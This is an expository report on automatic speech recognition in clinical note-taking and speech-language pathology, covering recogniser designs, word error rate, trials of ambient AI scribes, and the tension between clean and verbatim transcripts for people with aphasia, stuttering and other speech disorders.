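# Automatic speech recognition in clinical documentation and speech-language pathology: reliability, bias and clean-transcript evaluation

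## How speech recognition works and where clinics use it

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Doctors have dictated notes to it for years, and newer products draft a whole medical note from a recorded consultation. Speech-language pathologists (called speech and language therapists in the UK), who assess and treat disorders of speech, language and communication, want a written record of how a patient talks. The content of a medical note has to be right, but a speech assessment also depends on the hesitations, repeated syllables and wrong words, which many recognisers leave out or correct.

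### Dictation, ambient scribes and speech samples

In dictation, the clinician speaks the note itself, and a secretary or a program types it. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* compared several arrangements using simulated consultations. In one, the physician dictated to a medical secretary and corrected the typed note later. In another, the physician dictated to Dragon Medical One, a commercial recogniser that puts the words straight into the patient's record, and corrected errors immediately. In a third, the physician dictated to Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, and a GPT-based program arranged the transcript into a note. All three arrangements rely on a single speaker who talks in sentences meant for the record, sees the text soon afterwards and knows what it should contain.

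The last arrangement in the Swiss study recorded the entire consultation, as an ambient scribe does. Kuhn (2026) describes the process in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. A phone, tablet or laptop picks up every voice in the room and the background noise, measures the signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. A recogniser turns the numbers into a transcript, and other software works out who said what. A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then turns the transcript into a draft note in the required format. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft.

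Each stage works only from the previous stage's output. If the software assigns a doctor's question to the patient, the draft may state the question as a fact about the patient, in a sentence that reads perfectly well. Anything the patient shows by pointing or wincing is lost unless someone says it aloud. The audio is also harder to transcribe than dictation. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, lists alarms, ventilation, corridor noise, distance from the microphone, several people talking and specialist vocabulary among the factors that lower accuracy in a clinic, and warns that benchmark scores may not carry over to clinics.

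Clinicians already use these products routinely. Singapore General Hospital built its own, Note Buddy, from speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026) reports that it can process a conversation of about 96,000 words and handle speakers who mix languages. In England, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026) reported 19 suppliers on the national register in January 2026. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires users to review and approve the output before anyone acts on it, and warns that the products may work less well for people with speech disorders. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported that the audio and transcript should typically be deleted once the clinician has verified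 the summary, so a later reader will often have only the note.

Speech-language pathologists collect speech samples by asking a patient to name pictures, retell a story or just talk, and then write down what the patient says. *Articulation and Phonology*, a practice guide from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), describes a common measure for children who mispronounce sounds. The clinician transcribes the sample phonetically, with a symbol for each sound instead of ordinary spelling, and uses the percentage of consonants the child pronounced correctly to judge how severe the problem is.

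Manual transcription is slow, which is why there is interest in automating it. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* estimates that it takes one to two hours per minute of audio, though that figure is for day-long recordings of children's surroundings, which are messier than a clinic sample. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Usefulness of Automatic Speech Recognition Assessment of Children With Speech Sound Disorders*, compared a recogniser with pathologists on two standard South Korean tests, and *Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice* (2025) tested Whisper on a picture-naming task after stroke. The obstacle is that most recognisers are designed to produce standard spelling. *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) identifies automatic phonetic transcription that keeps the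 child's errors as an unmet need.

### From sound to words

Most current recognisers begin with an encoder, a neural network that converts digitised sound into a series of numerical summaries, each covering a few hundredths of a second. Recognisers differ in how they turn these summaries into text. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a system for more than 1,600 languages, comes in both of the designs relevant to this report.

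One is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. In Meta's version it adds a single layer of arithmetic on top of the encoder. For each short stretch of sound, that layer gives a probability to every letter (or piece of a word) and to a "blank", which stands for nothing new. In the simplest procedure the software takes the likeliest label for each stretch, merges identical neighbours and deletes the blanks. Writing the blank as a dash, the labels t t – h e e – become "the". The probability of a run of labels is a plain product:

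P(labels | sound) = P(label 1 | sound) × P(label 2 | sound) × P(label 3 | sound) × …

The model chooses each label without using the labels it chooses elsewhere. If a speaker says "the the", the letters appear twice and no step removes the repetition. However, a sound held for a full second usually merges into one letter, so the text does not show the prolongation, and even this design does not produce a phonetic record. Context also has some influence, because the encoder's summary of each stretch of audio includes the surrounding sound and reflects the ordinary speech it was trained on.

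The alternative is an encoder-decoder model, such as Whisper. It has a second network, the decoder, which writes the transcript a word or part of a word at a time. At each step the decoder combines the encoder's summaries of the recording with the text already written, gives a probability to every possible next word, adds a likely one and repeats until it reaches an end marker:

P(words | sound) = P(word 1 | sound) × P(word 2 | sound, word 1) × P(word 3 | sound, words 1 and 2) × …

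A speech recogniser chooses each word using both the sound and the preceding text, which can help it identify unclear words but can also cause errors. When the sound is clear, it determines the word. When the sound is faint, slurred or broken off, several words may fit it about equally well, and the preceding text decides among them. Training data are skewed toward typical speech, as the review *Transforming Speech-Language Pathology with AI* notes, so the decoder learns to favour common words in fluent order. It can therefore output a likely word instead of the one the person spoke.

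In *What Counts as an Error?*, for example, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran 11 recognisers on interviews with people who stutter. One speaker said "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff". A CTC model from NVIDIA wrote "just kind of bu bureaucratic stuff", which is nearly right. NVIDIA's encoder-decoder model, Canary, wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". It turned the fragment "bur" into a real word, "your", and that error may well have led to "self", because the model uses the words it has already written to predict the next one.

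CTC also fails, but differently. When another speaker struggled through several attempts at "therapy", the CTC model ended with "they they a rapi", while Canary produced "the tape, the tape, the repeat". The CTC output is obviously wrong, but Canary's consists of English words, and a reader without the recording might not guess that the patient had been talking about therapy. In extreme cases, a decoder can produce whole phrases that nobody said.

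The same kind of substitution can happen with drug names. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch-language ambient scribe used in a cardiology clinic changed *pantoprazole*, a stomach medicine, to *plantenzorg*, "plant care". In a finished product, it is hard to tell whether the recogniser or the note-writing model made the error.

Developers accept the risk because systems with text decoders make fewer errors on ordinary speech. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) keep a public ranking, the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, which covered 86 systems in March 2026. On short English recordings, the leading system, which has a text decoder, got 5.42% of words wrong on average. The best CTC model got 7.40% wrong and ranked 34th, though it ran about five times as fast. Meta's two designs allow a closer comparison because they share a type of encoder. Across five European languages, the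 version with a text decoder had an error rate of 4.39%, against 5.84% for the CTC version, but took about seven times as long. The recordings in this second comparison were of people reading aloud, where the fluent guess is nearly always right.

The gain can be much larger for speech that is hard to understand. *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) reports results on TORGO, a collection of recordings that includes speakers with dysarthria. The error rate was 50% for the better of two CTC models and 21% when a language model called Vicuna did the decoding. That is a great improvement if the aim is to understand the speaker, but it is weak evidence that the transcript preserves the sounds the speaker actually made.

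Overcorrection means replacing a speaker's actual error with the standard word or grammar. *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology* (2026) suggests that Whisper models transcribed children's clinical speech better than a fine-tuned model built around a large language model because the latter overcorrected. This explanation is an intuition that the paper did not test separately. Whisper also has a text decoder, so it presumably overcorrects too, but less.

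### What disordered speech gives the recogniser

Disordered speech is speech altered by a condition, and its acoustics differ widely between conditions. Aphasia is a disorder of language. According to *Aphasia*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD), it results from damage to the brain's language areas, most often from a stroke, and affects understanding, reading and writing as well as talking.

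In fluent aphasia, sentences may be long and easy to hear but contain wrong or made-up words. The fact sheet's example begins "You know that smoodle pinkered". Made-up words are in no dictionary, so a recogniser's decoder may replace them with real ones even when the signal is clear.

People with non-fluent aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop small words, saying "Walk dog" for "I will take the dog for a walk". The recogniser therefore receives a few words with long gaps between them. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that in interviews with people with either fluent or non-fluent aphasia, about 30% of the average recording contained no voice, compared with 18% for speakers without aphasia. Microsoft's default service stopped transcribing at the longer silences, so the researchers had to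 switch to a version that continues after them.

Dysarthria is a muscle problem caused by brain or nerve damage. It can affect the lips, tongue, throat or breathing muscles, and speech may be slurred, mumbled, too quiet, too slow or too fast, according to ASHA's *Dysarthria*. The words and grammar can be entirely normal, but the sounds match the recogniser's training poorly. Context helps the recogniser most in such cases.

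Someone who stutters knows exactly what to say but has trouble producing it in a normal flow. NIDCD lists repetitions of sounds, syllables or words, prolonged sounds, and interruptions known as blocks. A recogniser therefore receives extra fragments, stretched sounds and sudden silences in an otherwise ordinary sentence. In tests by Toyin and colleagues, prolongations gave the lowest error rates of any stuttering event, probably because a stretched word still resembles the word as normally spoken.

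A speech sound disorder is a difficulty with perceiving, producing or mentally organising the sounds of a language, and clinicians typically identify it in childhood. ASHA gives the example of a child who pronounces "shore", "sore", "chore" and "tore" all as something close to "door". When the child means "shore", a recogniser working from a clear recording could write "door", or use context to write "shore". The pathologist cannot tell from either spelling which sound the child replaced or what they replaced it with.

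### Word error rate

Nearly every test of a recogniser reports its word error rate (WER). Software lines up the output with a reference transcript, a human transcript that serves as the correct answer, and counts the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. In one recording that Toyin and colleagues used, the reference is "to callier center", which Whisper transcribed as "to cali or centers". This output has two substitutions ("cali" for "callier", "centers" for "center") and one insertion ("or"), so the WER is (2 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 100%. Canary's "to calgary center" has one substitution and a WER of 33%, although the error places the center in another city.

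WER can exceed 100% because N counts only the words in the reference, while a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. For example, if a patient in a naming test says "cup" and the output is "a couple of", one substitution and two insertions over a single reference word give a WER of 300%. Tests that call for one-word answers are therefore prone to extreme scores. An empty transcript always scores 100%, and Mei and colleagues gave this score to recordings that a service failed to transcribe. An inaccurate transcript can therefore score worse than an empty one.

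WER also depends on the averaging method. A tester can pool the errors from all recordings and divide by the total number of words, or calculate a WER for each recording and take the mean. Using the same transcripts of speakers with aphasia from the service Rev AI, Mei and colleagues got 12% by pooling and 19% by taking the mean. The mean gives a four-word answer as much weight as a four-minute story, and a single mistake raises the WER of the short answer far more.

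### Text normalisation and the choice of a correct transcript

Before scoring, testers usually apply text normalisation, a set of rules that make the output and the reference comparable, such as removing capitals and punctuation. Without these rules, a missing comma would count as an error. Scoring with only light rules can still count equivalent wording as an error. Toyin and colleagues removed only capitals and punctuation, so Whisper's "20 percent environmental" scored a 33% error rate against "twenty percent environmental".

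Punctuation can also change the error rate. The reference "you're a bully" was transcribed as "you're bullied", which has one deletion and one substitution. Counted by hand, that is two errors in three words, or about 0.67. The published figure is 0.5, which would fit if the software replaced the apostrophe with a space and so counted "you're" as two words and the reference as four.

Other rule sets go further. The one used for Srivastav and colleagues' leaderboard also converts number words to digits, standardises spelling and deletes fillers such as "um". Because it deletes fillers from both the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, a recogniser's score doesn't depend on whether it wrote every "um" or left them all out. Some of the leaderboard's reference transcripts also had repetitions and self-corrections removed before scoring. These removals would not matter for most uses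 of speech recognition.

Disfluencies are the fillers, repetitions, broken-off words, prolongations, blocks and restarts in speech. A verbatim transcript keeps them, along with the speaker's errors. A clean transcript, which some papers call "intended", gives what the speaker meant to say. Mei and colleagues show how much the two can differ by transcribing one sentence from a speaker with aphasia in five ways, all of which they consider defensible. The fullest version begins "H- h- he he wanted to", includes an "um" and a false start, and has fifteen words, counting fragments. The shortest removes the fillers, fragments and repetitions, which leaves the eight words "He wanted to, they were having a ball".

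A recording can have more than one correct transcript, and the tester's choice among them can change which recogniser scores best. Toyin and colleagues give two outputs for the same two seconds of stuttered speech, "and I got it" and "and i got i i got it". A person who stutters and is dictating an article would want the shorter one, but a therapist looking for the words that set off the stutter would find nothing in it to mark. If the longer one is the reference, the shorter one is missing three of seven words, a WER of 43%.

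## The case for automatic transcription with clinician review

Physicians spend more than half of their working day on electronic health records, according to Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) in *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*. Health systems that buy ambient scribes mostly justify the purchase by pointing to this burden. They accept that the drafts contain errors but consider them worth having because the clinician who was in the room reads, corrects and signs them. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* likewise describes the technology as producing drafts that clinicians approve before anything enters the patient's record.

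"Review" can mean anything from a glance to a line-by-line check. Elsayed proposes that, before signing, the clinician should at least read the medication list, the problems, the plan and the key negatives, such as symptoms the patient denied having.

The argument holds only if correcting a draft takes less time than writing a note and the clinician catches the errors that matter. Researchers have tested the first condition much more than the second.

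Many health systems adopted ambient AI scribes before the trial results were in. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that Kaiser Permanente gave them to more than 7,000 physicians at 17 medical centres and estimated that this saved 15,700 hours, or about a minute per visit. Afshar and Baumann (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that 556 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system had an ambient scribe by January 2026. The number of clinicians there who used remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Ambient scribes therefore sometimes replace a more expensive human scribe rather than a doctor's own typing.

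### Trials of time and burnout

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first randomised trials of these tools. The researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at UCLA Health to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing product, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and covered about 72,000 visits. Its main outcome was the change in time spent writing each note.

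Nabla reduced that time by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which was not distinguishable from no effect. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a drop of 41 seconds, while the control group got 18 seconds faster. The difference is 23 seconds, or under eight minutes a day for someone who writes 20 notes. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so if the averages cover every note, the saving on each note a scribe drafted was probably larger.

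Burnout improved somewhat more clearly. On a 50-point survey of burnout and working conditions, both scribe groups improved by nearly three points relative to the control group. Scores for task load and work exhaustion also improved, though for Nabla the confidence intervals just included zero. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, pools the two products and finds significant reductions in both task load and work exhaustion.

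Oddly, DAX users felt better without measurably saving time. One explanation is that a scribe makes the visit itself less tiring, because the doctor no longer has to type and listen at once. Another is that the physicians knew which group they were in and many had wanted a scribe, since the researchers recruited through department-wide emails and referrals from leadership. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

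Physicians in both scribe groups reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common. One mild patient safety event occurred. Because the ratings come from a survey, they leave out errors that physicians missed before signing the note, and those errors matter most to the case for review. John Mafi, the trial's senior author, concluded that the technology needs "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance".

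The Wisconsin trial was smaller but ran for longer. Over 24 weeks, Afshar and colleagues gave all 66 practitioners a scribe made by Abridge, with randomised start times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that time on notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.04) because the researchers had divided the usual 0.05 threshold between two main outcomes.

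The trial also found half an hour less after-hours work per day, but that result depended on a few extreme values. When Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3% of observations, the estimate fell to 0.19 hours and was no longer significant. The time saved on notes barely changed under a similar check.

They also scored a sample of 7,966 AI-generated notes for accuracy, and the average was 4.44 out of 5. However, the notes were scored against the transcript, as Xi (2026) explains in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*. If the recogniser misheard a drug name and the note repeated the mistake, the note would lose no marks. This kind of score tests the language model that writes the note but barely tests the speech recognition before it.

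The vendor can also change the software without notice. Afshar and Baumann point out that a scribe may behave differently in week 15 than in week 2. They checked the usage data every two weeks for sudden shifts and found none, but other hospitals that rely on the trial's result may be running a different version.

Less favourable results come mainly from measures of evening work. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 clinicians at an academic medical centre try two products in random order. One product saved about three minutes more per day than the other, and burnout scores fell with both. "Pajama time", the hours clinicians spend on records at home, changed little. The researchers suggest that the choice of volunteers and the timing of the study may partly explain this.

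Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a much larger comparison, though not a randomised one. Rotenstein and colleagues followed more than 1,800 scribe users and 6,770 other clinicians at five US institutions. Users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, and saw half a patient more per week. Time on records outside working hours did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved about three times as much documentation time, but only 32% used it that often. These clinicians chose to use it heavily, perhaps because it suited their patients, so getting others to use it more might not triple their savings. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said that such modest savings are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout that other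 studies have found.

Clinicians can also overestimate the benefit. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, most clinicians said they saved hours of after-clinic work every week. According to software logs, the heavier users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Burnout did not change significantly. By contrast, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That study compared the same programme before and after, with no control group, so the tool's novelty or a quieter month could explain part of the fall.

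Reviews that combine such studies disagree about how much time the tools save. They report a standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between groups by the spread of individual values so that studies with different measures can be averaged. *Application of artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gives a reduction of 0.72 for drafts that clinicians reviewed and edited, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.99. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* gives a reduction of 0.24 for ambient scribes, with an interval from a large time saving to a substantial loss, and rates the certainty as low. The first review covers AI documentation tools more broadly, which may account for some of the gap.

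Time savings also depend on the setting. In the simulated consultations of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% of the encounter, a reduction of 69%. The trials in working clinics did not find reductions near that size. Most studies of clinical speech recognition have also taken place in controlled or experimental settings, according to reviews cited in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*. That paper also cites a review of 29 articles by Ng and colleagues, in which many articles reported time savings and more complete records while others described difficulties.

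The evidence suggests that scribes save a typical user between a few minutes and 20-odd minutes a day, and that many clinicians find the work less draining. That is a real benefit, but a more careful review of each draft could use up the time saved. Reviewing 20 drafts a day for an extra minute each would take about as much time as scribes saved in the Wisconsin trial.

### Errors in notes that people write

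Defenders of automatic scribes also point out that doctors who write their own notes forget things, copy old text and write hours after the visit. *For the record*, a review of ambient documentation, puts the word error rate of professional transcribers at around 6%. If human notes contain as many errors as reviewed drafts, it would be unreasonable to reject the drafts for containing errors.

Comparing AI notes with physicians' notes is only useful if the same raters judge both by the same standard. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, using drafts from an AI scribe and physicians' notes across five specialties. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), raters found hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the recording, in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the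 same encounters. The study supports the claim that people also write things that were never said, but it found this more often in the AI notes, even though some of its authors worked for Suki AI, which sells a scribe. Fox and colleagues caution that the raters answered a single yes-or-no question and that, since they flagged a fifth of physicians' notes, their standard may have been unusually strict.

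An ambient scribe's notes can score higher than clinicians' notes on overall quality but lower on accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment. The clinicians' notes averaged 34.6 out of 40 and the scribe's averaged 37.06. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organisation. On accuracy, clinicians scored 4.83 out of 5 and the scribe 4.67, a small difference in a small sample.

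*Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which notes written with ChatGPT scored 35.9 on a standard quality scale, against 31.6 for dictated notes and 30.4 for typed ones. However, 4 of the 11 ChatGPT notes contained invented material. The scale gives credit for being complete, organised and easy to read, and language models are good at writing notes like that. A well-organised note with an invented finding may be more dangerous than a scrappy one, because its appearance gives the clinician no reason to check it again.

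In the largest comparison, researchers from the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribe products and 18 human clinicians (UW Medicine, 2026). Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were which, preferred the human notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for a back pain visit with background noise, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to epocrates.

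This test was harder on the scribes than ordinary use would be. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The human writers worked from recordings and didn't have to examine patients or keep to a clinic schedule, so their notes may have been better than usual. The raters also judged the scribes' drafts before any clinician had corrected them. The case for review rests on the corrected draft, so a fair test would compare signed notes written with and without a scribe.

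The scoring of notes is also unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes on the same kind of scale, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.07. Small differences in quality, like those in the 18 pairs, are therefore weak evidence in either direction, though the 23-point gap in the veterans' study is harder to dismiss. Human error is a good reason not to demand perfection from a scribe, but these comparisons do not establish that unreviewed drafts are as accurate as what clinicians write. Fox and colleagues' own audit found at least one verified failure in 31% of scribe notes.

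### Patients with disordered speech, and their therapists

These results cannot be assumed to hold for people with aphasia, dysarthria or a stutter. Lukac and colleagues' abstract gives the number of visits and specialties but not how patients spoke. Afshar and Baumann describe the patients by age, sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language (English in 98.1% of encounters) but do not mention speech disorders. The veterans' study used accents, noise and masks to make listening difficult, which is a different problem from a patient saying the wrong word.

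The 72,000 visits to the UCLA clinics almost certainly included some by patients with disordered speech, but an average over all visits would hide a bad result for them. Physicians could also choose when to use the scribe, and may have left it off when a patient was hard to understand. The worst drafts would then be missing from the results because they were never produced.

Review may also work less well for these patients. A doctor corrects a draft mainly from memory of the conversation. A doctor who understood the patient can fix the software's errors, but one who also had trouble understanding may mistake a fluent sentence in the draft for what the patient meant. Elsayed recommends offering manual documentation or a human scribe when a speech difference makes the software unreliable, which implies that review is not always enough.

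The argument that automatic transcription saves time is stronger in speech-language pathology. Even a clean clinic sample is slow to transcribe by hand, which takes time away from treating patients. A rough automatic transcript could let clinicians do an analysis they would otherwise skip, particularly if the aim is to count the different words a child uses or see which parts of a story an adult can retell. This depends on whether scores from automatic transcripts are close enough to those from manual ones.

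Trials of ambient scribes offer little guidance for speech-language pathology. A doctor can check from memory that the patient takes pantoprazole, but hardly anyone can remember exactly which words a patient repeated. The speech-language pathologist therefore has to replay the recording and compare it with the text, often more than once. Correcting a draft will still save time if it gets most of the words right and keeps the repetitions. If the software has removed the repetitions, the pathologist must listen to the entire sample to find them, which loses much of the time saved.

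## Clean and verbatim transcripts: the case for each

Most users of speech recognition want a clean transcript of what the speaker meant, with fillers and repetitions removed, but speech-language pathologists need a verbatim transcript that keeps them.

### What speakers want

Someone who dictates a text message wants to send what they meant to say, without their disfluencies. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, surveyed 61 people who stutter in the United States. Of the 45 who had used dictation, 42 used it for texting, and about half said they always or often had to revise or restate what they had dictated. One participant complained that "all my disfluencies are written down", which made the message unreadable, so they typed it instead.

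Researchers at Apple modified a consumer speech recogniser, and one of their changes deletes repeated words from the finished transcript. Together, the changes cut the word error rate from 25.4% to 9.9% for speakers with moderate to severe stuttering, a large gain for those who dictate.

Voice commands also benefit from clean transcripts. In *When Speech Recognition Gets Too Helpful for Language Learning*, Park (2026), an engineer at the language-learning company Speak, gives the example of a user who says "wha's the wathe like" and should still get the weather forecast. Park adds that language models handle polished text better. If so, clean text also suits ambient scribes.

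People with aphasia may depend on speech recognition more than most, because the condition often makes writing and typing hard too. Mei and colleagues recruited seven members of a Boston University group for people with aphasia. Six of them stated a preference among the researchers' five versions of the "having a ball" sentence, and all six chose the shortest and most heavily cleaned one. They strongly agreed that it came closest to what the speaker had meant.

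Participants also had reservations about cleaned transcripts and wanted users to be able to choose. Some who were early in recovery or still in speech therapy were interested in keeping a less cleaned transcript as a record of their progress.

Six people is a tiny sample, and five of the seven recruits already used speech recognition often or frequently. If half of all people with aphasia preferred the cleanest version, the chance that all six people in a random sample would choose it would be less than 2%, but this sample was not random. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that clean text is merely something engineers impose on people with aphasia.

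*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists rated possible tools. The people who stutter generally found clean transcripts more useful than verbatim ones. Most of the pathologists gave verbatim transcripts high scores for assessment, documentation and planning therapy, and were more neutral about clean ones. The paper does not give the size of these differences. The questionnaire went out through pathologists' networks and local communities, and most respondents who stutter rated their stuttering as mild to moderate, so people who stutter severely or avoid therapy may be under-represented.

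*STEAMROLLER* (2026), which describes a system for repairing stuttered speech, provides similar evidence. Its developers consulted people who stutter, and two-thirds said that stuttering made them harder to understand, especially at work. Two-thirds also stressed the need for instant correction in presentations, phone calls and interviews. People who agree to discuss a repair tool probably like the idea of repair more than most people who stutter do. Even so, a third of those consulted wanted to compare the original with the repaired version.

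Other people who stutter object to the idea that their speech needs repair. According to *Cripping AI* (2026), whose discussion of stuttering draws on work at the nonprofit AImpower.org, many want the option of verbatim captions, partly to make disfluency seem normal and partly because stuttering is part of their identity. The paper quotes Christopher Constantino, a speech-language pathologist who stutters: "Our pauses, hesitations, and silences carry semantic weight". On this view, a company that deletes every stutter from its captions is deciding for speakers how they should sound.

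In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, likewise value verbatim text because it gives speakers control over how a transcript represents them. They also found that a software update can take that control away. An older version of Whisper transcribed one clip as "So, j-j-j-j-j-just", but a newer version, which was more accurate overall, wrote "so just".

The same person can want both kinds of transcript. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), researchers asked four people who stutter what they wanted in different situations. The participants cared mainly about content when using voice commands, texting, or talking with friends and family who knew how they spoke. When they spoke with people unfamiliar with stuttering, they saw value in a transcript that showed it. Tatianna, a small business owner, recalled a job interview at which her stuttering came across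 as a lack of competence, and wished she had an accurate record to argue her case. Adedotun, a medical student, thought captions that marked a stutter would help listeners know when it had ended.

Two of the four put self-acceptance first in therapy and cared less about the exact type of each stutter. One of them added that people working on fluency might need that detail, because different techniques suit different kinds of stuttering.

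### What clinicians count

Clinicians have less room for preference, because several of their standard measures are counts of the very things that cleaning removes.

Stuttering frequency is the clearest example of information that a clean transcript omits. Lea and colleagues graded their participants on the Andrews and Harris scale. A speech-language pathologist listened to each person read aloud, talk about a topic and converse, then calculated the percentage of words with a disfluency. Up to 5% is mild, 6% to 20% is moderate, and above 20% is severe. Someone who stutters on 45 words in a 300-word sample is at 15%, or moderate. A perfectly clean transcript would show no disfluencies, so a clinician who relied on such transcripts would rate every patient at the bottom of the scale.

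Fillers and restarts can show that a speaker is searching for a word or replanning a sentence, but they are hard to interpret because everyone produces them. The annotation scheme of FluencyBank, an archive of recordings of people who stutter, treats fillers such as "um" as typical disfluencies rather than stuttering. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, two people who stutter and work with speech data questioned that rule because fillers are often part of their own stuttering. Another speaker in the study said she often uses a small filler to get past a block. A transcript that keeps the "um" at least lets the clinician decide how to interpret it.

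Paraphasias are errors in which a speaker with aphasia says the wrong word or the wrong sounds. In a semantic paraphasia, the speaker substitutes a word related in meaning, such as "cupcake" for "cookie". In a phonemic paraphasia, the speaker gets some of the word's sounds wrong, as in "tookie". Clinicians distinguish the two because a semantic paraphasia suggests difficulty choosing the word, while a phonemic one suggests difficulty assembling its sounds. If a speech recogniser writes "cookie" in both cases, a clinician reading the transcript can't tell that an error occurred or which kind it was.

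A standard measure of children's language is average utterance length, the number of words, or meaningful parts of words, per utterance. Removing disfluencies has little effect on this measure because clinicians normally leave fillers, fragments and repetitions out of the count. Software does more harm when it also corrects grammar. Park describes a learner who says "she coming" and gets the transcript "she is coming". The correction lengthens the utterance from two words to three and hides a grammatical error. A child with a language disorder who leaves out "is" could therefore appear to have longer utterances and better grammar than they do.

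A "clean" transcript can be one that only leaves out disfluencies or one that also corrects mistakes. Mei and colleagues offered their participants versions that differed only in fillers, fragments and repetitions. None corrected the grammar, and even the cleanest kept a false start ("He wanted to, they were having a ball"). The survey is evidence that some people with aphasia want their disfluencies removed, but the researchers did not ask whether participants want software to correct their words.

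### The CHAT convention and a worked example

Researchers have long been able to keep disfluencies in a transcript and still use it for other purposes. Brian MacWhinney developed the CHAT conventions (Codes for the Human Analysis of Transcripts) to study child language, and AphasiaBank, the archive that supplied Mei and colleagues' recordings, also uses them. The transcriber types what the speaker said and adds a short code to each disfluency or error, and a companion program called CLAN counts the codes.

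Suppose a man with aphasia is describing a picture and says "the b- b- boy um boy is taking the cupcake cookie". Counting each fragment as a token, that is 11 tokens. A recogniser writes "the boy is taking the cookie", which is six words. One way to write what he said in CHAT is:

`the &+b &+b boy [/] &-um boy is taking the cupcake [* s:r] [//] cookie .`

The recogniser's version lacks five of the 11 tokens, and CHAT has a code for each.

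| What the speaker did | How CHAT marks it | Tokens missing from the recogniser's text |
|---|---|---|
| Broke off at the start of "boy", twice | `&+` before each fragment | 2 |
| Said "um" | `&-` before the filler | 1 |
| Repeated "boy" | `[/]` after the first "boy" | 1 |
| Said "cupcake", then corrected it to "cookie" | `[* s:r]` for a wrong word related in meaning, `[//]` for the correction | 1 |

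If the man had stopped at "cupcake", the transcriber could have added the intended word as `[: cookie]`. A zero marks a word the speaker left out, so the learner's sentence becomes `she 0is coming`. Other codes mark wrong word endings and ungrammatical utterances, and a separate set marks blocks and prolongations.

Against a clean reference, "the boy is taking the cookie" contains no errors and has a WER of 0%. Against a verbatim reference it has five deletions:

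WER = (0 + 5 + 0) / 11 = 45%

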